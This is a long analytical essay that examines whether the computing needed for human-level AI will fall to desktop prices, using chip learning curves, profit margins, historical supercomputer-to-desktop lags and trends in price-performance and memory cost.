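Few people have made this argument at length. It usually appears as a caution in work on another topic, such as a forecast that multiplies the price of one chip by the number of chips needed to match the brain.

In Mother Jones' *Human Power Computers Are Not Too Far Over the Horizon* (2018), the journalist Kevin Drum estimated the price of matching the brain's computing power. He put that power at about 30 petaflops (30,000 trillion operations a second) and multiplied the price of the cheapest fast chips by several hundred. He warned readers not to take the result too seriously, because joining the chips into one machine, with power supplies, air conditioning and support circuitry, "increases the cost dramatically".

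Drum still guessed that within about a decade almost any AI researcher who wanted a computer as powerful as the brain would be able to afford one, though he specified that he did not mean one "for your desk". N, the number of chips needed, can also fall quickly. Drum's figure was several hundred, but only four years later NVIDIA released the H100, and about thirty of those supply 30 petaflops at their rated 16-bit speed.

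An older version of the argument is about the network that connects a cluster's processors. In 2002 a contributor to a mailing list for people who build clusters from ordinary PCs calculated that 100 teraflops, an optimistic figure for human-level AI, would cost $39.7 million at $397 per gigaflop. Robert G. Brown, a physicist at Duke University, replied in *Hardware Progress* (2002) that intelligence was likely to be a "tightly coupled" problem, in which the processors constantly have to wait for each other's results. He wrote that the network matters far more than processor speed in such a cluster, and that networks improve more slowly.

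Today's language models partly support Brown's objection. Designers put 72 GPUs in one rack, with very fast links, because chips that share a large model constantly exchange data. But a model that fits on one chip needs no such network, so the objection wouldn't apply if human-level AI could be made that small.

The most detailed numbers come from *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), an essay that Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders wrote for a forecasting contest. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in applied physics. Their standard is stricter than this report's definition of human-level AI. "Transformative" AGI must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work by robots, at or below the cost of human labor, and must already be widely used.

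They argue that earlier estimates of the brain's computing power, around 10¹⁵ operations a second, are far too low. A real neuron, they say, is about 1,000 times as complex as a unit in an artificial network, and it computes all the time instead of only when it fires, which adds another factor of 100. That gives 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second, at least a million times Moravec's figure.

They expected an H100 to do about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and to cost $2.50 an hour to rent at scale. An AI that needed as much computing as the brain would take 100,000 to a million H100s and cost $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. Their target is $25 an hour, which also has to cover training and robot bodies. They conclude that the cost must fall at least 100,000-fold.

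They thought better hardware alone would not deliver that. Computing per dollar had been improving by about 27% a year, and fifteen more years at that pace would bring a 38-fold gain. They reserved the last five of the twenty years to 2043 for building enough factories and power plants. They thought a gain of at least tenfold was almost certain, and put the chance of at least a hundredfold at 48% and of at least a thousandfold at 8%. The rest of the saving would have to come from an AI that needs far less computing than the brain.

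They were especially doubtful about electricity. At 10²¹ operations a second, the power for one AI would cost about $100,000 an hour. Electricity is a small part of a cluster's cost today, but it would be the largest part if chips became a hundred times cheaper. It is also harder to reduce than the price of chips, because transistors of the present kind need a minimum voltage to switch cleanly at room temperature, whatever their material or shape.

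From these numbers, "Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" derives a 16% chance that running costs fall below $25 an hour by 2043. This estimate assumes that researchers have invented the algorithms for transformative AGI, to which the paper gives a 60% chance, and found a way for it to learn faster than humans do, to which it gives 40%. The "<1%" in the title comes from multiplying ten such probabilities, including those for cheap robots, enough new factories and no major war, to get 0.4%.

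The 16% estimate comes from combining ten equally likely guesses about how much computing the AI needs with five levels of hardware progress. The guesses range from a hundred-thousandth of a brain or less to a hundred thousand brains or more. The combinations that cost less than $25 have a total probability of 15.6%. Four more, with a total probability of 9.8%, cost exactly $25, so a slightly higher limit would have raised the estimate to about 25%.

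A $1,000 desktop is a much harder target because Grace's figure for its cost is $0.16 an hour, less than a hundredth of $25. On the same grid, the chance of reaching $0.16 by 2043 is between 1% and 10%. The range is wide because the lowest row covers every AI that needs 10¹⁶ operations a second or less, and almost all of the desktop's probability comes from that row.

When the two posted their essay on an online forum, one reader objected to this part. He argued that if the brain really did 10²⁰ or more useful operations a second, matching human vision should take millions of times more computing than anyone had ever used, yet programs already matched people on a range of visual tasks. By the same measure, he said, GPT-3 should have been about as capable as a brain with 1,000 neurons. He also thought the essay set separate targets for software and hardware when good progress in one could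 make up for slow progress in the other. He later conceded that the essay did discuss AIs needing much less computing than the brain.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders answered that they had never claimed an AI must imitate neurons in detail, and that AI was already better than people at some tasks. They said they used the brain as a starting point and spread their guesses widely around it. Their grid fits that description, but the 16% still depends on a guess that every row is equally likely.

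Newer systems suggest that the lowest row deserves more than a tenth of the probability. The eight-H100 server that runs DeepSeek-R1 for about sixteen people is rated at roughly 8 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. Each person's share is about 1/200,000 of the essay's lower estimate of the brain's computing power, 10²⁰ operations a second. The model is not human-level, but it writes programs and solves difficult mathematics problems, which would be very surprising if such work needed anything close to that estimate.

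### How a supercomputer's performance reached the desktop

ASCI Red, which Intel built for the US Sandia National Laboratories, is a useful test of the sceptics' argument because it used ordinary PC processors. In June 1997 it was the world's fastest computer, with over 7,000 Pentium Pro chips and a measured speed of 1.07 trillion 64-bit operations a second. Intel sold the Pentium Pro to PC buyers in large numbers, but ASCI Red still cost about $50 million.

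Nobody ever sold ASCI Red, or a copy of it, at a desktop price, but a different machine later brought its speed to the desktop. In June 2012, 15 years after ASCI Red reached 1 trillion operations a second, AMD released a $499 gaming card, the Radeon HD 7970 GHz Edition, rated at just over 1 trillion 64-bit operations a second. At 32-bit precision, which is enough for most AI work, the lag was 11 years, since AMD's $199 Radeon HD 4850 reached 1 trillion operations a second in 2008. The lag in practical speed was somewhat longer, because the cards' ratings are theoretical maximums.

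The same thing happened to the $39.7 million cluster that Brown criticised. It would have needed PC processors with a combined speed of about 100,000 gigaflops. In 2022 a single RTX 4090, at $1,599, could reach about 83,000 gigaflops, so in twenty years N fell from tens of thousands of machines to roughly one card.

The sceptics were right that the leading machines would stay expensive, but wrong that the computing those machines did would never reach mass-market prices. The HD 7970 GHz Edition, a card for home computers, matched the speed of ASCI Red, a supercomputer the size of a large house. By then the fastest supercomputer, Sequoia, was about 15,000 times faster than either.

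Desktop memory has caught up much more slowly. ASCI Red had almost 600 GB in 1997, while the AMD card had 3 GB. An ordinary desktop with 16 GB in 2026 still has less than 3% of ASCI Red's memory. A human-level AI that needed as much memory as ASCI Red had would not fit on that desktop, even though a good gaming card could easily do the arithmetic.

Colossus also starts from a much higher price. ASCI Red's arithmetic performance had to become about 100,000 times cheaper before a $499 card could match it, while Colossus's would have to become 7 million times cheaper to fit in a $1,000 desktop. The 15-year lag is therefore a poor guide to clusters that cost billions of dollars rather than tens of millions.

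### Two price trends from 2008

One forecast seems to contradict the sceptics. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2008 report by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University, estimated how much computing it would take to imitate a human brain at different levels of detail. One of the simpler levels, a network of spiking neurons, would take 10¹⁸ FLOPS. Grace reports that they estimated $1 million would buy that much by 2042 on the price trend for commodity computers, or by 2019 on the trend for supercomputers. These dates seem to imply that large machines were getting cheaper much faster than small ones.

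The projected date for a more detailed imitation, which would need 10²⁵ FLOPS, was 2087 on the commodity trend and 2044 on the supercomputer trend. The dates imply that the amount of computing $1 million buys grows tenfold about every 6.4 years on the commodity trend and about every 3.6 years on the supercomputer trend.

But the supercomputer trend doesn't fit a budget of $1 million. It reaches 10¹⁵ FLOPS in 2008 when extended backwards from 2019. IBM's Roadrunner at Los Alamos did reach that speed in 2008, but it was the fastest machine in the world and cost roughly $100 million. The trend therefore looks like a forecast for the fastest machine at any price. Top supercomputers gain speed faster than commodity computers because governments pay for more processors each time, as well as better ones.

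On that reading, the supercomputer forecast did well. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge, became the first machine to exceed 10¹⁸ FLOPS on the standard 64-bit test. This was only three years later than forecast, but Frontier cost about $600 million. Summit, which cost $200 million, had already passed that speed at 16-bit precision.

The supercomputer trend was far too optimistic as a forecast of what $1 million would buy. In 2015 Grace found that hardware cost about $3 per gigaflop, so $1 million bought about 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOPS. The supercomputer trend gives more than 200 times that amount, and the commodity trend gives about a fifth of that amount. At the price of Colossus in 2025, $1 million bought about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOPS at 16-bit precision, and 10¹⁸ FLOPS still cost $35 million.

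That is about 13 times what the commodity trend predicts for 2025. Lower precision accounts for the difference. An H100 does 32-bit arithmetic at about a fifteenth of its 16-bit speed, and at 32 bits the price of Colossus is almost exactly on the commodity trend. Sandberg and Bostrom's supercomputer date is therefore no evidence that clusters get cheap faster than ordinary computers. Their slower trend predicted the price of a cluster much better, and AI developers beat that trend only because their programs could work with less precise arithmetic.

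## How production volume lowers the cost of a chip

People use "economies of scale" for three different effects. A company that sells more chips divides the design cost among more buyers. Its engineers also get better at making a chip as they make more of them. Other firms develop better materials and factory equipment, which improve chips whether or not the company sells many. All three effects lower the price buyers see, but the first two eventually stop lowering it, and a forecaster who expects them to continue like Moore's law can be wrong by a factor of thousands.

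### Spreading the cost of the design

The optimists' formula for the average cost of a chip is F ÷ n + c, where F is the one-time cost, n is the number of chips made, and c is the further cost of making each one. F is large for a modern chip. The consultancy International Business Strategies has estimated that designing a chip for a 5-nanometre process, the class of technology used for the H100, costs about $540 million. Much of that goes on software and testing. The masks, the stencils a factory uses to print the circuit, add tens of millions at most.

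The table uses $540 million for F. It compares a small chip that costs $200 to make with a large AI chip assumed to cost $6,000.

| Chips sold | Design cost per chip | Average cost, small chip | Average cost, large AI chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $54,000 | $54,200 | $60,000 |
| 1 million | $540 | $740 | $6,540 |
| 100 million | $5.40 | $205 | $6,005 |

Increasing production from 10,000 chips to 1 million cuts the cost of each small chip by a factor of 73. Another hundredfold increase, to 100 million, cuts it by a factor of less than four, and saves only 8% on the large chip. The savings level off around n = F ÷ c, where the average cost is twice c and more volume can at most halve it. The small chip reaches that point at 2.7 million copies and the large one at 90,000.

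The leading AI chips have sold in such large numbers that design cost is a small share of their price. By Epoch AI's estimates, NVIDIA had shipped about 3.6 million H100s and H200s (a version with more memory) by the end of 2024, at around $25,000 each. Spread over those chips, a $540 million design cost would come to $150 per chip, or 0.6% of the price. Even if NVIDIA spent ten times that much, design would account for only 6%.

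A leading chip factory is a much bigger one-time cost, about $20 billion, but NVIDIA doesn't own one. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, recovers the cost of its factories from all its customers through the price of each wafer, the silicon disc that is cut into chips. So for NVIDIA, the factory cost is part of c.

### Learning by producing

In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of what determines the cost of airplanes. He looked only at better manufacturing of a fixed design, according to *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016), and left out improvements from new designs. The rule that economists took from his work, Wright's law, is

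C(n) = C(1) × n^(−b)

where C(1) is the cost of the first unit, C(n) the cost of the nth, and b a number that differs between products. Each doubling of cumulative output, the total made so far, multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). The percentage saved at each doubling is the learning rate:

learning rate = 1 − 2^(−b)

At a learning rate of 20%, b is about 0.32. A thousandfold rise in cumulative output is ten doublings, which cut the unit cost about ninefold. Cutting the cost a thousandfold takes about 31 doublings, or two billion times the cumulative output. If the hundredth human-level machine cost $1 million, learning alone would lower the price to $1,000 at roughly the 200-billionth machine, or 25 machines for every person on Earth.

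How much production must grow to cut a chip's cost a thousandfold depends heavily on the learning rate, the percentage by which cost falls each time cumulative output doubles. At a learning rate of 28%, the cut takes 21 doublings, or about two million times the output. At 10%, it takes 66 doublings, which no industry could achieve.

The best-known measurements of how production volume lowers chip costs come from Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*. They studied DRAM, a computer's working memory, using quarterly data from 1974 to 1992 on 32 firms and seven generations of chips, from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits. Firms don't publish their production costs, so they inferred them from prices, market shares and an assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price.

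They estimated learning rates between 10% and 27% for the different chips, with an average of 20%. People in the industry usually quoted 28%. That figure came from a comparison of average prices with total output in 1964–75, which did not account for other changes.

Most of what chipmakers learn with experience is how to produce fewer defective chips. Irwin and Klenow report that as much as 90% of a new chip's output can be defective at first, and that experience can reduce this to under 10%. If the cost of processing a wafer stays the same, raising the share of usable chips from 10% to 90% cuts the cost of each usable chip to one-ninth. Eliminating the remaining defects would cut that cost by only another 10%.

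Manufacturers also throw away a larger share of large chips, because each one is more likely to contain a defect. If defects land at random, the share of flawless chips is about e^(−DA), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the chip's area in square centimetres. With one defect per 10 square centimetres, 45% of chips measuring 8 square centimetres have no defect, compared with 67% of chips half that size. Manufacturers can still use some defective chips by switching off the faulty part. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) note in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that NVIDIA's largest chips had approached the maximum size that factory equipment can print. Since 2024 the company has built its main data-centre GPUs from more than one piece of silicon.

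*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the learning to deliberate work on reducing defects, rather than to volume as such. The study also found that manufacturers lose some of what they have learned when they move a new process out of the plant where they developed it.

Much of what firms learn from making a chip applies only to that product, which is a more serious limit for the optimists. Irwin and Klenow tested whether experience with one generation of memory chip lowered the cost of the next. It made a substantial difference in only two of seven cases, and none in the two newest generations. Each generation lasted three to five years, so firms kept having to start learning again.

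AI chips have a similar problem. Epoch AI estimates that total shipments of the H100 and H200 rose from 39,000 at the end of 2022 to 3.6 million at the end of 2024, or about six and a half doublings. Another six and a half would bring the total to more than 330 million. NVIDIA shifted to newer chips long before shipments could reach that total. By January 2026, the newer B300 brought in most of its AI revenue and the H100 less than 10%, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

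### Volume or time?

Measured learning rates may also overstate the effect of volume. Suppose a chip gets 20% cheaper every year while its cumulative output doubles every year. Plotting cost against cumulative output would show a learning rate of 20%, even if the whole saving came from equipment improvements that would have happened at any volume.

This happens whenever both trends are exponential. If cost falls as e^(−mt) and cumulative output grows as e^(gt), where t is time, then cost also follows Wright's law with b = m ÷ g. The economist Devendra Sahal pointed this out, and *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) found that his explanation describes real industries very well. The paper used 10 to 39 years of cost and production data on each of 62 technologies, including transistors, DRAM, aluminium and beer. Production had grown roughly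 exponentially in almost every case.

The researchers then made forecasts from various past dates, using only the data available by then. They compared Wright's law with a generalised Moore's law, in which cost falls by a constant percentage each year whatever the volume. Wright's law forecast best, but only slightly. Another rule, in which cost depends only on how much an industry makes in the current year, did worse over short periods. Nagy and colleagues took this as a sign that industries learn from experience as well as saving money by producing on a larger scale. A formula that combined Wright's law with Moore's law matched past data well but forecast so badly that they dropped it. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found only a slight advantage for Wright's law. When one law predicted too low a cost, the other usually did too.

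The two laws give the same forecast as long as output keeps growing at its usual pace. They differ when demand suddenly surges, which the optimists expect human-level AI to cause. If cumulative output in the example above rose eightfold in one year instead of doubling, Wright's law would predict a 49% fall in cost, while Moore's law would still predict 20%.

The memory-chip data can't settle how much of the learning came from production and how much from the passage of time. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend to their calculation, the average learning rate barely changed, at 18%. But the rate for the 1-megabit chip fell from 18% to 1%, while the rate for the 4-megabit chip rose from 19% to 32%. Firms are unlikely to have learned so much more from making one chip than from making the one before it. More likely, output and time moved so closely together that the calculation couldn't separate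 their effects. An earlier study by Harald Gruber, which they cite, found no significant learning in DRAM after allowing for time and current output. A later study, *Learning by Doing and Multiproduction Effects Over the Life Cycle*, found smaller learning effects after allowing for firms that make several kinds of memory chip at once. These effects were strongest early in a chip's life.

The Second World War provides a better test because governments ordered weapons according to the needs of the war, so production didn't simply rise with time. In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) used a very large wartime dataset to separate the effect of production experience from that of outside technical progress. They found that the two had contributed roughly equally to lower costs.

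This supports the optimists' belief that demand itself makes things cheaper, but it halves the estimated effect. If the same split applied to memory chips, only about 11 percentage points of a measured 20% learning rate would come from experience. A thousandfold rise in output would then cut the cost of a chip by a factor of about three, rather than nine. Tanks and aircraft are very different from chips, so the split for chips may well be different.

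### Why transistors got cheaper faster than chips

Learning at 20% per doubling can't explain how computing became millions of times cheaper. Most of that came from putting more on each chip:

cost per transistor = cost of the chip ÷ transistors on the chip

A factory's costs depend mainly on how many wafers it processes and how many steps each one needs. If engineers fit twice as many transistors into the same area and the chip's cost stays the same, the cost per transistor halves. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* reports that the number of components per chip doubled every year at first and every two years later. At the slower pace, twenty doublings take 40 years and make each transistor about a million times cheaper if the chip's price stays the same.

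The memory chips in Irwin and Klenow's study ranged from 4 kilobits to 16 megabits, a 4,096-fold increase in capacity that took the industry about 18 years. If a 16-megabit chip sells for the same price as a 4-kilobit one did, each bit is 4,096 times cheaper. To get the same saving from higher production volume alone, at a 20% learning rate, the industry would have needed 37 doublings of output, or more than 100 billion times as many chips.

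The optimists' forecast of a thousandfold fall in price therefore depends almost entirely on new designs. Mass production helps mostly by paying for the research and factories needed to develop and make them.

### Who pays for progress when computing splits up

For decades, buyers of ordinary computers paid for improvements in chips. Thompson and Spanuth (2019) describe how this worked in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*. The first computers were so expensive that they were worth buying only for a few uses, such as defence and space. As manufacturers invested in better and cheaper chips, more industries began to use them, and the new sales paid for the next improvement. Because nearly everyone used the same kind of universal processor, offices that bought PCs also helped pay for the better processors that physicists later used.

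In a 2021 article with the same title, Thompson and Spanuth argue that this cycle has reversed. When universal processors improve more slowly, people wait longer to replace them. According to lecture slides on the article from the Computer System Design Lab, the usual life of a PC rose from four years to five or six, and that of a smartphone from 23 months to 31. Slower replacement reduces the sales money available to improve the processors. Users with demanding programs then have more reason to switch to specialised chips, which leaves even less money for universal ones.

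Their argument depends on how long a specialised chip stays ahead of universal processors, because its buyers need enough time to recoup the cost of a separate design. At the height of Moore's law, universal processors improved by 48% a year, so a specialised chip that was twice as fast lost its lead in under two years. From 2008 to 2013 they improved by 8% a year, a rate at which the same lead would last nine years.

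The slides also give the number of chips at which specialising becomes worthwhile. For a chip 100 times as fast as a universal processor, that number fell from 83,000 to 15,000 when progress slowed. For a chip only twice as fast, it was a million before the slowdown.

Thompson and Spanuth expect computing to divide into a "fast lane", where programs run on powerful specialised chips, and a "slow lane", where they run on universal processors that hardly improve. J. Storrs Hall predicted that hardware would change to suit AI, and it has, but fewer kinds of buyers pay for a specialised chip than for a universal one.

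Similarly, NVIDIA now designs its data-centre GPUs mainly for AI, though scientists still buy the same chips. Scientists often need 64-bit arithmetic, while AI works well with 16 bits or fewer. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the 16-bit speed of these GPUs doubled every 1.4 years, but their 64-bit speed doubled only every 2 to 3.8 years, depending on the model.

Desktop owners benefit partly from AI companies' large chip orders. NVIDIA's gaming cards have Tensor Cores, the circuits it introduced in 2017 for the arithmetic in neural networks, so AI companies help to pay for a part that home users also get. But gaming cards don't use high-bandwidth memory, so large orders for data-centre GPUs don't lower the cost of a gaming card's memory. They may raise it for a time, since memory makers can use the same factories for both kinds of memory, and memory was already scarce in 2026.

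### How many AI chips the industry makes

AI chips are well past being a small niche, where Thompson and Spanuth's concern about divided volume would matter most. Epoch AI's January 2026 estimates add up to about 8 million AI chips in 2024. These include 2.7 million H100s and H200s, and most of the others came from Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The NVIDIA figures are approximate because Epoch AI calculates them from NVIDIA's revenue and estimated prices (Epoch AI, *Methodology*). Still, 8 million is hundreds of times the 15,000 at which a very fast specialised chip starts to pay.

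It is also far below the volume of a consumer product. Manufacturers sell roughly 250 million PCs and more than a billion smartphones a year. AI chips make up for this with their price. In 2024, H100s and H200s brought in about $67 billion at $25,000 each. To bring in as much by selling the $200 chips in the earlier example at cost, NVIDIA would have had to sell 335 million of them. That revenue can pay for a great deal of research, so AI hardware hasn't been left short of money by splitting off from ordinary computers.

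Production has kept growing. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom, which supplies most of Google's TPUs, shipped roughly 800,000 of them, with the combined computing power of 2 million H100s. That is a pace of over 3 million TPUs a year.

Two years earlier, Google had received about 560,000 TPUs in a quarter, with the computing power of about 180,000 H100s. The number of chips per quarter had since grown by only about 40%, a modest change for Wright's law, while the average chip had become nearly eight times as powerful. Nearly all of the gain came from new designs with more computing power in each chip, and part of it came from using larger chips, which also cost more.

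### How much of the price is profit

A buyer pays the price of a chip rather than its cost, and the two can be far apart when few companies sell it. Irwin and Klenow used a standard model of competition between firms that make the same product. If s is a firm's share of the market and e is the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%, then

price × (1 − s ÷ e) = cost of making one more chip

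They took e to be 1.8 for memory chips. A firm with no rivals would then charge 2.25 times its cost, and two equal firms would each charge 1.4 times their cost. With 18 equal firms, about the average number making each type of memory chip in their data, the price would be only 3% above cost. The first firm to sell a new memory chip often faced up to 20 competitors later, so part of the fall in memory prices came from shrinking profits rather than cheaper production.

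NVIDIA has had much less competition. It reported a gross margin of 75% for the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying to make the goods sold, so NVIDIA charged about four times what its products cost to make. If that average applied to the H100, a chip sold for $25,000 would cost about $6,250 to make, close to the $6,000 in the earlier table.

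A large market share doesn't fully explain this. According to Voronoi's *Ranked*, NVIDIA supplied about 65% of the AI computing power that the main vendors shipped in the last quarter of 2025. With that share and the memory-chip value of e, the model gives a price of only 1.6 times cost. But the model assumes every firm's chips are interchangeable and factories can meet demand, and neither was true for AI chips. Much AI software runs on CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, so customers can't easily switch.

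A lower price did little to help AMD compete with NVIDIA in the third quarter of 2024. Epoch AI estimates that AMD's MI300X cost $12,500, half the price of an H100, and had about a third more computing power in 8-bit arithmetic. NVIDIA still sold eight times as many H100s and H200s as AMD sold MI300Xs. Del Sozzo and colleagues find that AMD and Intel have narrowed the performance gap with NVIDIA, but not by enough to threaten its position.

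Some customers avoid NVIDIA's margin by designing their own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU v6e costs about $4,100, roughly a sixth of the H100's price, and it has 93% of the H100's 8-bit speed. This comparison somewhat overstates Google's advantage, because the TPU came out two years later and has less memory, and the $4,100 excludes Google's design costs. Even so, it suggests that a determined competitor could sell AI chips for much less than NVIDIA does.

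Optimists can reasonably expect competition to lower prices, but profit margins can be removed only once. Besides its production costs, NVIDIA spent about 10% of its revenue on research and development, which someone has to pay for. If competition lowered prices until they covered only these two costs, they would fall by about 65%, or nearly threefold. Suppliers have margins too (TSMC's was 56% in 2024), so prices could fall somewhat further, though TSMC also needs money for its next factories.

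The eight-H100 server that runs DeepSeek-R1 costs about $350,000. Suppose competition cut the server's price to 35% of that, and NVIDIA then made a thousand times as many H100s as it had by the end of 2024, with costs falling 20% at each doubling of production. That would be 3.6 billion chips, enough for 450 million servers, and each server would still cost about $13,000.

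## What a dollar of hardware has bought

Engineers have to design chips that do more for the same money to bring the DeepSeek-R1 server from $13,000 down to $1,000. They have done this for decades, but arithmetic has become cheaper much faster than memory, so the expected pace depends on whether the AI needs more of one or the other.

### How fast arithmetic has become cheaper

The newest estimate comes from Epoch AI. For each quarter from 2023 to 2025, it divided the total peak speed of the AI chips sold by their total cost, adjusted for inflation. The peak speed a dollar bought grew about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November 2026, still gives that figure.

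The estimate covers only three years, and its 90% confidence interval runs from 36% to 66% a year. Until mid-2024, most of the money went on H100s and price-performance rose by only 6% a year. It then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell, NVIDIA's next generation of chips. But a longer comparison supports the average. After inflation, NVIDIA's GB300 of 2025 costs about 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 and is roughly 200 times as fast, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much computing. Over those nine years, that is also a rise of 49% a year.

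Studies of 32-bit arithmetic over longer periods find somewhat slower progress. *GPU computational performance per dollar* (Giattino, Mathieu and colleagues, 2023) provides an inflation-adjusted series drawn from Epoch AI's data. In Steven Ponce's chart of that series, the best card of 2008 performs about 500 million operations per second per dollar, and the best of 2022 performs over 50 billion. That is a hundredfold gain in 14 years, or a doubling every 2.1 years. An earlier Epoch AI study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, including many that were poor value, found a doubling every 2.5 years.

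Del Sozzo and colleagues studied only NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs, from 2007 to 2025, but they covered memory as well as arithmetic.

| | Growth per year, each GPU | Doubling time, each GPU | Growth per year, each dollar | Doubling time, each dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 62.3% | 1.4 years | 40.8% | 2.0 years |
| 32-bit arithmetic | 51.4% | 1.7 years | 31.3% | 2.5 years |
| Memory size | 23.4% | 3.3 years | 9.0% | 8.0 years |
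| Memory bandwidth | 22.6% | 3.4 years | 7.8% | 9.2 years |

GPU performance per dollar improved more slowly than GPU performance because prices rose. The average launch price rose 14.8% a year, doubling about every five years. The price of each year's fastest GPU rose 22.7% a year.

The study's oldest and newest GPUs show how far memory has fallen behind. The Tesla C870 of 2007 cost about $1,500 and had 1.5 GB of memory. The B300 of 2025 costs about $55,000 and has 270 GB. For each dollar, the B300 does about 180 times as much arithmetic, but it has only five times as much memory and less than three times the bandwidth. (The C870 had no 16-bit circuits, so this compares its 32-bit speed with the B300's 16-bit speed.)

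These per-dollar rates are approximate because NVIDIA seldom publishes prices for its data-centre GPUs, and large customers negotiate their own. The researchers found a launch price for only 68 of the 102 GPUs. They also didn't adjust for inflation, so the real gains were a little faster. The memory trend is less certain, because memory per dollar varied a lot between GPUs of the same age.

The price of ordinary computer memory is also falling more slowly than it used to. AI Impacts has calculated that the price of a gigabyte fell tenfold about every five years between 1957 and 2020, but that at the pace since 2010, a tenfold fall would take about 14 years. One reason is that each memory cell holds its bit as a small electric charge, and engineers have struggled to make the cell smaller without losing the charge.

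### Gains that can't be repeated

Some of the progress in arithmetic came from changes that manufacturers can't repeat, or can repeat only a few more times. Del Sozzo and colleagues credit two of them, NVIDIA's first 16-bit circuits in 2016 and its Tensor Cores in 2017, with raising 16-bit speed roughly tenfold.

Another source of speed is lower precision. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second if each number has half as many bits. In 2024 NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, presented a thousandfold gain in eight years, from the P100's 19 trillion operations a second to the 20,000 trillion of a Blackwell GPU, the B200. But the P100's figure was for 16-bit numbers, while the B200's was for 4-bit numbers and assumed that half of them were zero, so that the chip could skip them. In ordinary 16-bit arithmetic, the B200 does 2,250 trillion operations a second, a gain of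 about 118-fold. That is still very fast progress, but designers have already gone from 16 bits to 4 and can halve the number only twice more before they reach a single bit.

Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that the trends will continue at these rates, because reducing precision and joining several pieces of silicon into one GPU may soon yield smaller gains. Moravec pointed out that people have wrongly predicted the end of progress in chips since at least the 1970s. Still, anyone who extends the 49% rate another twenty years assumes that engineers will find new improvements as large as the past ones.

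### How long a machine takes to reach $1,000

If a machine costs P dollars today and price-performance doubles every T years, then

years until it costs $1,000 = T × log₂(P ÷ 1,000)

The logarithm is the number of times the price has to halve. The table uses three starting prices: $300,000 for a server with eight data-centre GPUs, Hall's $1 million, and $300 million for a cluster of about 6,000 AI chips.

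| Price today | Halvings needed | Doubling every year | Every 1.7 years | Every 2 years | Every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $300,000 | 8.2 | 8 years | 14 years | 16 years | 21 years |
| $1 million | 10.0 | 10 years | 17 years | 20 years | 25 years |
| $300 million | 18.2 | 18 years | 31 years | 36 years | 45 years |

Hall's schedule, in which the price of an AI falls from $1 million in 2020 to $1,000 in 2030, requires computing power per dollar to double every year. None of these studies found a pace that fast over a long period. At Epoch AI's rate, his machine would reach $1,000 in 2037, within the ten years he allowed for error. With a doubling every 2.5 years, it would reach that price in 2045, outside his margin.

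Measured progress has also been faster than some sceptics assumed. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected computing per dollar to improve by about 27% a year, or 38-fold in fifteen years. Del Sozzo and colleagues found a rate of 40.8% a year for 16-bit arithmetic, which would bring a gain of about 170-fold over the same period.

At the measured rates, a starting price a thousand times higher delays the date by 17 to 25 years. These figures assume that all parts of the machine get cheaper at the same rate. If memory is the main expense, as it may well be for large models, the wait could be much longer. Memory per dollar in data-centre GPUs has doubled every eight years, and at that rate the $300,000 server would take 66 years to reach $1,000. That is probably too pessimistic, because the trend is slow partly because NVIDIA switched to more expensive high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and a buyer could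 accept a cheaper kind. At the recent rate for ordinary memory, the wait would be about 35 years.

### What $1,000 buys in late 2026

Moravec, Kurzweil and Hall all forecast how much computing $1,000 would buy in the 2020s, and their forecasts can be checked against hardware sold in late 2026. The RTX 5070, one of NVIDIA's mid-range gaming cards, is closest to that budget. Tom's Hardware's *Get the cheapest RTX 5070 around this Black Friday* (2026) listed one on sale for $839.99 in late November.

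The card has 12 GB of memory with a bandwidth of 672 GB per second. It is rated at about 31 trillion 32-bit operations a second, or between 60 and 120 trillion 16-bit operations, depending on how precisely it adds up the results. NVIDIA advertises 988 trillion, but that figure is for 4-bit numbers when half of them are zero.

Moravec's forecast for arithmetic speed has held up well. He expected $1,000 to buy 100 trillion operations a second in the 2020s, and the RTX 5070 roughly reaches that speed in 16-bit arithmetic. This comparison makes his forecast look better than it was, because he was counting the instructions of a general-purpose computer, while a graphics card reaches its top speed only on suitable work.

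He was wrong to expect memory and speed to grow together. He estimated the brain's memory at 100 terabytes, over 8,000 times as much as the card has. His two estimates for the brain imply one megabyte of memory for every million instructions per second. If one 32-bit operation counts as an instruction, the RTX 5070 has about 1/2,600 of that much memory for its speed.

$1,000 buys far more memory if it is the ordinary kind that plugs into a PC. The National (2026), a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reported that a 32 GB kit on Amazon's US site rose from $52 in June 2025 to $250 in September 2026. At those prices, $1,000 bought about 615 GB in 2025 and 128 GB in 2026. Moravec's 100 terabytes would have cost about $160,000 in June 2025. If prices fell from that level at the pace since 2010, $1,000 would not buy 100 terabytes until the mid-2050s. If the much lower estimate of 12.5 GB for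 what a brain has learned is right, $1,000 already buys more than enough memory to hold it.

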